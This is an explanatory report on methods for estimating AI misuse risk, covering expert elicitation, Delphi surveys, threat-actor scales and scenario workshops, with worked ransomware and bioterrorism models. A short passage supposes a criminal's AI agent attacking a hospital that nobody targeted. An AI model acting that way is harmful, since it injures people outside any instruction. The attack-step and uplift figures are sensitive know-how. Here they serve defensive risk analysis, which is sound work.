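# Expert Elicitation of AI Misuse Risks and Scenario Workshops for Finding Crucial Considerations

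## Two kinds of question to put to experts about AI misuse

Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain specialists' judgements, usually as probabilities or quantities with a stated uncertainty. A scenario workshop is a facilitated meeting where a small group builds and explores several possible futures. Researchers apply both methods to AI misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. The organisers of an elicitation choose which events to ask about in advance and ask experts how likely or damaging they would be, while workshop participants look for considerations that everyone has so far missed.

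Ransomware is a convenient example because it is a current worry and a familiar crime. Criminals break into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand payment for the key. In double extortion, they also copy the files and threaten to publish them. According to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, from October 2026, the security firm Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, and 84% of the victims among them reported that attackers had used AI. A month later, Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, reported AI-automated attacks by a ransomware group called 3AM, in a story about attacks on schools. The poll covers whether attackers used AI, but does not estimate how much of the damage they could not have done without it.

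### One worry, two questions

An insurer, a police force or an AI developer could ask experts how much expected annual damage rises if AI models can do X. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts a question of this form in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The researchers fixed nearly every detail of the scenario in advance. The attackers were at the middle level of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. They entered through software exposed to the internet and used double extortion against small firms with money or valuable data. X was completing a particular task from one of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of hacking problems used to score AI models. For each level of ability, the experts estimated quantities such as the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes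 in a year, the chance of success at each step and the cost of a successful attack. The researchers combined the answers into a distribution of yearly losses in US dollars. They planned to collect up to 50 estimates from each expert, all for quantities they had chosen beforehand.

We could instead ask the same experts an open question: what about this problem would change our plans if we knew it? Suppose a government agency plans to fight ransomware by paying for backups at small firms. The plan assumes that victims pay to get their files back. Coker (2026), in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, reported a talk by Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI. McArdle said that gangs had so far used AI mainly for speed, for example to pick out the most important data on a network or to run the first stage of a negotiation by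 chatbot, while the overall course of an attack had stayed the same. He expected this to change in 2027, with the theft and sale of data growing alongside extortion. Backups restore lost files but don't stop gangs from selling stolen copies. If gangs earned most of their money from stolen data, the agency would have to reconsider the whole plan, and it would not have learned this from a more precise estimate of losses from double extortion.

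McArdle works for a company that sells protection, and a conference talk is weak evidence for a forecast. These weaknesses matter less here than they would for an estimate, because the open question is meant to collect candidates that someone can then check. McArdle's candidate already has some support, since Murray and colleagues observe that the group Cl0p, once well known for double extortion, increasingly just steals data.

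Risk managers have long separated identifying risks from analysing them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. It lists scenario analysis among the techniques for identifying risks, and the Delphi method among those for analysing risks already identified. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates in rounds and may revise them after seeing the panel's reasons. The order matters because a panel can estimate only the risks it is given. Murray and colleagues accept this limit in their own work, writing that a wholly novel AI-enabled threat is an "unknown unknown" and would need a different approach from theirs.

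### The basic terms

Koessler and Schuett distinguish misuse, which is intentional, from accidents, in which nobody intends the harm, and from structural risks, which grow out of economic, political and social forces such as competition between developers. For example, a gang that uses a chatbot to negotiate ransoms is misusing AI, while a company whose AI agent deletes its files by mistake has had an accident. Questionnaires do not always separate these categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. One category covered people who use AI for cyberattacks and weapons. Another covered dangerous capabilities, whether the harm came about through misuse, an AI system with the wrong goals or an accident. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five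 years at 21.5%, but that figure covers more than misuse.

Uplift is the increase in what a malicious actor can achieve with an AI system, compared with a stated baseline, which is the level of risk or success assumed without the AI capability in question. To use invented figures, if a ransomware gang would cause $20 million of damage a year without AI and $30 million with it, the baseline is $20 million and the uplift is $10 million, or a factor of 1.5. The same model can show a different uplift in different studies because their baselines differ. Murray and colleagues compare against a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task in their study. Studies of biological risk often compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

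A baseline without AI is also becoming harder to observe. Murray and colleagues could use statistics from before criminals had widely adopted AI, but later researchers will increasingly have to reconstruct the baseline from old data. A baseline of zero poses a separate problem. Murray and colleagues give the example of an amateur hacker attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which they assume does not happen today. Any multiple of zero is still zero, so experts would have to estimate the new risk in absolute numbers, with no existing figure to start from.

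A crucial consideration, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an argument, idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about what to pursue, not merely adjust it. The agency with the backup plan might enlarge its budget if it learned that ransomware losses were 20% higher than it had thought, but it would need another plan if it learned that gangs had stopped encrypting files.

### Two meanings of "scenario"

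Both groups of researchers use the word "scenario", but with different meanings. In risk modelling, a scenario is one specific course of misuse, from the source of the risk to the harm. Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios for cybercrime and espionage, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. For example, ransomware against small firms and ransomware against large firms are separate scenarios.

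In foresight, the study of possible futures, a scenario is a coherent account of how the world, or a large part of it, might develop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four such scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for AI capabilities up to 2030. They range from stagnation to faster progress. Ransomware might appear in any of them, under quite different conditions.

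The standards for a good scenario also differ. A risk modeller wants scenarios that cover much of the expected harm, and will attach probabilities to their steps. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been prevalent in the past and dropped those they judged unrealistic. Scenario planners, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), require a scenario to be plausible, consistent and relevant to the decision, and to challenge what the organisation expects. Plausible here means that it could happen, not that it is likely, and planners do not rank the scenarios in a set by probability. A history of frequent attacks therefore makes a scenario more useful to a risk modeller, but may make it less useful in a workshop, where participants already expect such attacks. A reader can easily mistake a workshop's story for a forecast, or assume that nine well-chosen attack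 paths explore the range of possible futures.

### Why measurement does not settle the matter

Measuring the risk of AI misuse would be better than asking experts about it, but there is little data on most serious forms of misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a shortage of data on realised harms that can be linked directly to AI. It makes an exception for biological weapons, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But would-be attackers had little help from AI in those years, and the bound may not hold once they have more.

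Even for a common crime like ransomware, records are incomplete. Calculating the damage requires knowing how often attacks succeed, but there is no good public source for this because attackers say little about their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Determining how much AI contributes is even harder. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of 2025, cite a count in which the volume of data taken by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%. But they judged that AI had contributed only to a limited extent to the growth in data theft, and that other factors probably mattered more. They found that AI was adding to the speed and scale of attacks, but that its effect on their frequency remained unknown, partly because better detection also increases the number of attacks recorded.

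Tests by developers and outside testers show what an AI model can do, but the harm also depends on who has access to it, whom they attack, how well the victims defend themselves and what else the attackers lack. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues object on these grounds that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than for risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a model's performance in tests before release and its usefulness or risk in the real world. Scores can overstate a model's ability if it met the test questions during training, or understate it if the testers failed to draw out its full ability. One model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but it remained unclear how much that raised the danger, since a would-be attacker must still obtain materials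 and equipment and carry out difficult procedures.

A controlled trial comes closer to measuring the quantity of interest. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. For biological and chemical weapons, national law, international treaties and the danger of publishing harmful information restrict what researchers may test, so they often substitute a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Murray and colleagues note, in the cybercrime study, that nobody can run a realistic trial with the most capable state hackers, and that a trial covers only systems that already exist. Policymakers meanwhile face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

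Expert judgement fills the gap between test scores and harm, but it is not a measurement of harm. The panel of Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. The researchers describe such figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The figures also need care because the threshold for catastrophe included both more than a million deaths and, as an alternative, more than $100 billion in financial loss. Cybercrime as a whole already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, by the estimates that Murray and colleagues cite. An expert who thought of money and an expert who thought of deaths could therefore have given very different probabilities for cyberattacks while expecting the same events.

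### Where the two methods come from

Both methods owe much to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that grew out of work for the Air Force. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer used the Delphi method there to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. They sent successive questionnaires to the experts and kept the experts apart so that nobody would defer to a more senior or forceful colleague.

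Nuclear engineers later took up structured elicitation for a similar reason. They needed probabilities for reactor accidents that had never occurred. The best-known example is NUREG-1150, a risk assessment of five American nuclear power plants that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1990. AI researchers still refer to it, for example in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of language models as members of expert panels. Murray and colleagues follow nuclear practice when they break a risk into steps and ask experts for the values that data cannot supply. The analogy is imperfect because criminals, defenders and police keep adapting to one another, which reactor parts do not do, so Murray and colleagues expect to revise and replace their cybercrime models.

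Scenario planning goes back to Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND on how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Kahn and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as an imagined chain of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. Pierre Wack brought the approach into business at the oil company Shell. Abdelwahed and colleagues recount that in the early 1970s Shell's planners prepared several scenarios, including one in which oil-producing states restricted supply and one in which growth continued without a crisis. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through a similar disruption.

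Shell's success made scenario planning famous, but one case is little evidence of how often it works. Scenario planners hope to counter tunnel vision, the habit of attending to the most familiar futures, but Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that they succeed as mixed. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveyed tools for thinking about AI's future, from fiction and expert surveys to workshops and role-play, and concluded that none can reliably predict it. The more modest case for using them is that people who have considered a wider range of futures should meet fewer surprises, and that they gain a common language for discussing which futures to aim for and which to avoid.

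## Mapping the relevant actors

Elicitation and scenario workshops begin with different lists of actors. An elicitation needs a list of threat actors, meaning people, groups or states that might carry out the misuse, sorted by skill, resources, intent and number. A workshop needs a list of strategic actors, meaning any party whose choices shape the future, sorted by power, interests and available actions. For ransomware, a risk modeller would distinguish several kinds of gang, while a workshop facilitator might treat the gangs as one party alongside insurers, police forces, AI developers and the governments that pursue or shelter criminals.

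### The operational capacity scale

Murray and colleagues asked their panel about ransomware gangs in the middle of a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC). Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues devised the scale for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report on the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Risk modellers later applied the scale to misuse. The figures below for the lower levels follow Murray and colleagues and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and the description of the top level follows *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

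- OC1, amateur attempts: limited professional expertise, several days of work and up to $1,000.
- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts: one person with broad security skills, several weeks and up to $10,000, with personal equipment but no existing access to the target.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats: the equivalent of ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, with major attack infrastructure already in place.
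- OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence agencies of powerful states.
- OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions, with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

The levels classify operations, not people. The same agency can run an OC4 operation against a routine target and an OC5 operation against a target its government badly wants. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, not as separate groups. Modellers tend to turn them into types of people, because a panel has to picture someone. In Murray and colleagues' models, OC2 is a lone criminal or a group of up to three, and the OC3 ransomware attacker is an affiliate with some ability to build its own tools, seeking ransoms of about $100,000.

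The distinction matters more once attackers have AI. If an amateur with a strong AI model can do the work of ten professionals, the amateur's operation belongs at OC3. A modeller can represent this uplift either by moving the attacker up the scale or by keeping the attacker at OC1 and raising the chance of success. Doing both would count the same uplift twice.

The scale also predicts some attacks better than others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reused it to study the theft of research ideas from AI companies and identified 44 ways to steal them. Experts consulted for the study rated human intelligence (getting information out of people) as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. For example, overhearing a careless researcher at a conference requires no budget or hacking skill.

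AI companies use the scale to state how well they protect their models. A system at RAND's second security level, for example, can "likely thwart" most OC2 operations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this defines the attacker in numbers but gives no probability for "likely". A bigger gap for estimating misuse is that the scale leaves out attackers' motives and how many attackers there are. An extortion gang and an employee with a grudge can both fall under OC3, and a level's definition doesn't depend on how many groups have reached it.

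### Profiles with six attributes

Ranking actors on a single scale works well if their skill, money, staff and time rise together, but often they don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes rating each separately. The taxonomy is mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These developers cannot recall a model after release, so they have to consider possible attackers beforehand.

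Zhang began by reading the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026, looking for descriptions of attackers who might use AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Two companies could therefore both report that a model gives little help to low-skilled attackers but mean quite different people.

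Zhang's alternative is a profile with one tier for each of six attributes:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Prompts existing chatbots | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more |
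| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. It combines the planning time before terrorist attacks with the time hackers spend inside a network before someone notices them, and Zhang treats both as rough proxies.

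Two example profiles show why it helps to separate the attributes. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and has access to a university laboratory, little money and several months. The other is a gang of five with up to $1 million that wants a payoff within a week. AI would help them differently, even though both might be described as "moderately capable". The graduate already knows the subject and would mainly need help with planning, so Zhang suggests testing a model with participants who have expertise. The gang lacks knowledge about its targets, so a test should measure how well the model provides it.

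The same profiles suggest that the tiers will be hard to apply consistently. The gang rents its infrastructure, but Zhang assigns it to a tier defined by owning and controlling infrastructure. Zhang places the graduate, who has barely gone beyond consumer chatbots, in the tier for people who run their own models. Zhang defends the taxonomy by argument and did not have independent raters classify the same actors, which would be the obvious next test.

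More detail also means more possible profiles. Five attributes with five tiers each and one with four allow 12,500 combinations. A panel has time for only a few, so someone still has to choose which actors to pair with which targets and methods. The attributes also omit motive, which affects the harm. A gang that wants a ransom needs a victim who can still pay, whereas a saboteur with the same resources has no such need. Motive and the number of actors therefore need separate questions.

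### Actors who shape a future

A workshop's list of actors starts from the organisation that commissions the workshop. The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* describes how two foresight practitioners sorted everything relevant to a strategy meeting into their own organisation, the players it deals with and the wider context. The players, or "transactional environment", included senior decision-makers and partner organisations. The context included cybersecurity and election outcomes. They kept the three categories separate to test how they would act in a world they had not expected or chosen.

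Whether an actor counts as a player or as part of the context depends on who is doing the mapping. A national regulator can negotiate with an AI developer, so it should treat the developer as a player. A town's police force has no influence over the same company's decisions, so for the police the company is part of the context. A group that treats an actor it cannot influence as a player will tend to write scenarios in which persuasion solves the problem.

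Facilitators also differ on when to make the list. The OECD practitioners mapped their players before building any scenarios. In *Scenarios* (2024), a British government worksheet for planning a workshop, participants identify stakeholders and their goals in an optional step after describing four futures, and then consider what each future means for those stakeholders. This order is useful for finding out who would gain or lose, but less useful for finding out who could have changed the course of events, because participants have already written the futures by the time they name the actors.

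Participants then sort the names on a power-interest grid, according to each actor's power over the issue and interest in it. The management scholars Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann call actors with a lot of both "players", those with interest but little power "subjects", those with power but little interest "context setters", and everyone else "the crowd". In a workshop on ransomware, a national cyber agency would be a player and the small firms that gangs attack would be subjects. A large cloud company might be a context setter until an attack on its customers raises its interest. Context setters are often worth the most discussion, because people who plan around the actors already in the room tend to forget them.

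The grid gives every actor a position but doesn't show how the actors affect one another. Michel Godet, a French foresight scholar, and his colleagues developed the MACTOR method around 1990 to map these effects. Participants first write down each actor's objectives and means of action, which gives them a list of available moves. They then fill in two matrices. The first records how strongly each actor can influence each other actor, from 0 for no influence to 4 for the power to threaten that actor's existence. The second records how strongly each actor supports or opposes each objective.

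### A worked influence matrix

Suppose a group scores how much four actors in the ransomware problem influence one another. The numbers are invented. In each cell, the number before the slash is the row actor's direct influence on the column actor, and the number after it also includes influence through one intermediary.

| | Government | AI developer | Insurers | Gangs | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
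| Government | – | 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 12 |
| AI developer | 1 / 2 | – | 0 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 8 |
| Insurers | 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 | – | 2 / 3 | 3 / 7 |
| Gangs | 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 | – | 5 / 9 |
| Total dependence | 3 / 7 | 4 / 8 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 11 | |

In MACTOR, an indirect route is only as strong as its weaker link. The government has little direct influence over the gangs, who live abroad, so it scores 1. But it has an influence of 3 on the AI developer, which has an influence of 2 on the gangs because it can close their accounts. This route therefore adds 2. The route through the insurers, who can refuse to cover ransoms, adds another 2. The total of 5 is the highest in the table. A group that had looked only at direct influence would have concluded that the government could do almost nothing.

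We next weight each actor's position by its power, using a simplified form of Godet's coefficient. We multiply an actor's share of total influence by its influence divided by the sum of its influence and dependence, then rescale the results to average 1. The government gets 12/36 × 12/19, or 0.21, which becomes 1.64 after rescaling. The rescaled values for the other actors are 0.86 for the developer, 0.62 for the insurers and 0.88 for the gangs.

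Suppose the government proposes a ban on paying ransoms. The group scores the government's position as +3, the developer's as 0, the insurers' as −2 and the gangs' as −4. The plain sum is −3, so the opponents appear stronger, but the weighted sum is about +0.2, which makes the two sides nearly even.

The matrix is more useful for the arguments it provokes, such as whether insurers can cut off the gangs' money, than as a forecast. If the group had scored the government's support as 2 instead of 3, the weighted total would have been −1.5. The scores are also only ranks, and adding them assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. The pattern of alliances can be spurious too. If the developer and the gangs both opposed compulsory identity checks for AI users, MACTOR would record them as agreeing, although their reasons would have nothing in common and they would never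 work together.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about actors as well as risks in an online Delphi study. It ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number qualified to rate each of the 24 risks ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 experts were qualified.

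For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, under two policy scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures specifically against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The average probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0% under business as usual (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with mitigations. For dangerous capabilities it fell from 21.5% to 12%, for the concentration of power from 18.0% to 11%, and for competition between developers or states from 16.6% to 7%. Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

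The experts also rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all risks. Affected stakeholders were rated only 2 to 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI were rated 4 to 5 for responsibility but only 3 to 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies were also rated highly responsible. Companies that supply computing power and data had a median vulnerability rating of 2 for most risks.

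*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's summary, calls this a "responsibility gap". Such a gap is normal in itself. Saeri and colleagues point out that passengers are the most vulnerable to air accidents, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act, but the researchers argue that AI has few equivalents. The gap also follows partly from how responsibility was defined. The definition included the ability to address a risk, so people with little power were bound to score low, however much they stood to lose.

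The experts also disagreed about what responsibility means, which more data would not settle. One argued that holding regulators responsible for AI fraud is like holding judges responsible for crime, since a regulator's job is to make others act. Another compared AI to a knife and thought that at some point the user becomes more responsible than the maker. The panel reached consensus, defined as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median, on 81% of the ratings of extreme vulnerability but only 14% of the moderate ones.

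The probabilities of catastrophe deserve more caution than the ratings of actors. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% came from Europe or North America. The survey described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The probabilities for separate risks cannot simply be combined into the probability of at least one catastrophe, because the same events could cause several.

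At least one expert counted ordinary cybercrime towards a catastrophe. This expert read the $100 billion financial threshold as $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading it over five years, and judged that attacks involving AI already exceeded that yearly amount.

### How a list of actors can mislead

The most obvious danger is leaving someone out. None of the seven kinds of actor in the Delphi study was an attacker. That made sense for a question about who should address a risk, but reusing the list for a workshop on misuse would leave out criminals and hostile states. The closest category is the AI user, whom Saeri and colleagues define as someone who uses AI systems without significantly modifying them. That definition excludes a criminal who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model.

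A list can also put different actors under one name. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their category of infrastructure provider combined suppliers of data with suppliers of computing power, though the two have different responsibilities. Conversely, one organisation can fill several roles. One expert noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each develop and deploy AI, and suspected that the panel blamed them as developers for problems they could only fix as deployers, for example by limiting who has access.

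States are the hardest actors to map. The worked matrix gave "the government" a single row, which treats it as one decision-maker. In his 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison showed that this assumption leaves out how agencies follow their own routines and officials bargain with one another. In the ransomware case, a police force may want software companies to fix a flaw at once, while an intelligence agency would like to keep using it. Splitting the government into two rows would reveal this conflict, which an average score hides. But going from four actors to five raises the number of cells to fill from 12 to 20, so facilitators should split an actor only where its parts would make different moves.

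Many lists also assume that defenders will not adapt. Suppose, with invented figures, that gangs make 1,000 attempts a year and AI raises their success rate from 10% to 15%, so that successful attacks rise from 100 to 150. If insurers respond by demanding better security and this cuts the success rate by a third, the number returns to 100. The business-as-usual scenario in the Delphi study assumes no new AI-specific measures, so its probabilities describe what would happen if defenders did not respond in this way. One expert expected defenders to use the same AI tools as attackers, and thought that large attacks would continue but that victims would detect them and recover more often.

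AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do not fit well into any of these lists. Zhang's measure of organisational capacity counts people, so one criminal directing a hundred agents falls into the lowest tier, even though the agents may divide the work much as a syndicate would. The Delphi study's actors were all human institutions or roles. An expert on that panel observed that most websites can hardly distinguish an agent on someone's device from the device's owner.

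It is unclear whether an AI agent should count as a tool or an actor. If a gang's agent attacks the firm it was told to attack, it adds to the gang's capacity and doesn't need its own entry. If it then attacks a hospital that nobody chose, the gang's motives no longer predict the target. Workshop participants could then give the agent its own row in the matrix, but the people running an elicitation would first have to decide whether the hospital attack is misuse or an accident.

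## Turning a misuse risk into quantities that can be estimated

Few experts could say how much extra damage AI will let ransomware gangs do next year. A risk model breaks the harm into factors, such as the number of gangs and their chance of success, so that experts can estimate each separately and modellers can combine the estimates. The modellers choose a scenario, list its factors, set the baseline, choose an indicator of what an AI model can do, and ask experts how each factor changes as the indicator rises.

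### The risk formula

Murray and colleagues use four factors for cybercrime:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Here is the formula with invented figures for one kind of ransomware attack:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 75 | × 1.5 |
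| Probability of success | 4% | 5% | × 1.25 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $240,000 | × 1.2 |
| Expected annual harm | $40 million | $108 million | × 2.7 |

No factor rises by more than half, but the harm nearly triples, an uplift of $68 million a year. Murray and colleagues call the combined change in the first two rows "volume uplift" (1.8 in this example) and the change in the third "efficacy uplift". A government needs the separate factors to decide which defences to pay for, because different defences work on different factors. Arrests reduce the number of gangs, software updates make attacks less likely to succeed, and backups reduce the cost of a successful attack.

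Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When there are hundreds of successful attacks a year, expected harm is similar to the harm in an ordinary year, but this isn't true for rare disasters. A 1% annual chance of an event that kills a million people equals 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though nobody would die in almost every year.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

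A lone fraudster and an intelligence agency differ in all four factors, so each kind of attack needs its own model. Murray and colleagues, a team led from SaferAI, described attacks by their actor, target and vector (the type of attack). They did not treat motive and level of defence as separate dimensions, because they thought the actor and vector together indicate the motive, and the target indicates the defences. They took the actors from the five-level OC scale and the targets from American and British lists of critical infrastructure. They started with a list of vectors from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, but had to rework it with experts because an entry such as "phishing" covers only one step of an attack.

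In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations. They applied four rules to shorten the list for the cybercrime study. Besides favouring common attacks and removing unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, they kept only those where they expected AI to help attackers by a non-negligible amount, and dropped near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained:

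| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Deceptive emails and payment fraud | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion | Same |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Same |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Same |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small firms of this type |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms of this type |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure facilities |
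| OC4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure facilities |
| OC5 | Espionage | Targets of interest to states |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs because Murray and colleagues wanted to see whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended victims, which they call "target uplift".

Because the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help, the average uplift across the nine models would probably overstate the uplift for cybercrime in general. Their preference for common attacks creates a bias in the opposite direction, because it leaves out new kinds of crime that AI may make possible. Murray and colleagues accept this second bias because their forecast covers the next 12 months, when they expect novel attacks to make up a fairly small part of the risk. This argument is weaker for longer forecasts.

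### Success as a chain of steps

The probability of success usually hides the most detail, so modellers divide it further. Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 "tactics", from researching a target to causing the final damage. They include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. The probability of overall success is then a product:

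P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". In the ransomware example, four steps with probabilities of 50%, 50%, 40% and 40% multiply to give the 4% in the table. If AI raises the probability of the last step to 50%, the product becomes 5%. Even if AI made the last step certain, the product would be only 10%, because the attackers would still have to complete the other three.

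The conditions in the formula matter because attackers who succeed at one step tend to be good at the next. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The skilled gangs complete both steps 64% of the time and the others 4%, so the average is 34%. Multiplying the average for each step, 50%, would give only 25%. An expert who answers the conditional question correctly will say 68% for the second step, because most of the gangs that reach it are skilled.

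The modellers combine probabilities differently when attackers have alternatives. If two independent ways into a network work 30% and 20% of the time and a gang can try both, its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. If trying one rules out the other, its chance is that of whichever one it chooses.

Modellers must also decide how finely to divide the steps. Small steps are easier to think about and match the narrow skills that AI tests measure. But Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who judges whether a state agency will get into a network draws on knowledge of every route it might use, and a list of specific routes will miss some. Experts may also picture different routes, so that their combined estimates describe no attack that could happen. The researchers therefore stop dividing once an expert can estimate a step, or when data exist for the whole step but not for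 its parts.

### Linking the factors to an AI model's abilities

Next, the modellers need figures for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues drew these from historical rates and case studies and had experts review them. To test whether a reviewer was checking the figures, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, and a reviewer who catches a planted error may still accept a plausible figure that is wrong.

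The capability indicator is usually a benchmark, because these are cheap to run and can be repeated on each new AI model. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, selected five from each benchmark, and asked what each factor would be if a given task were the hardest an AI model could solve. To save effort, they did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

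An expert who says that a gang's success rate rises from 4% to 5% at the third task is inferring a lot from one hacking problem. Neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people, which several of the nine scenarios depend on. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% later that year. Once AI models solve every task, the panel's answers can no longer distinguish between them.

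### A model of lone attackers and epidemics

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, applied the same approach to an event that has never happened. In this event, an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

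Righetti used the results of two hypothetical trials instead of a benchmark score. In one, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work for a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. In the other, AI helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The model has six parameters. Where a cell in the table below has three numbers, they refer to people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

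| Parameter | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Share of those who also overcome practical obstacles | 67% / 33% / 33% | Unchanged |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
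| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

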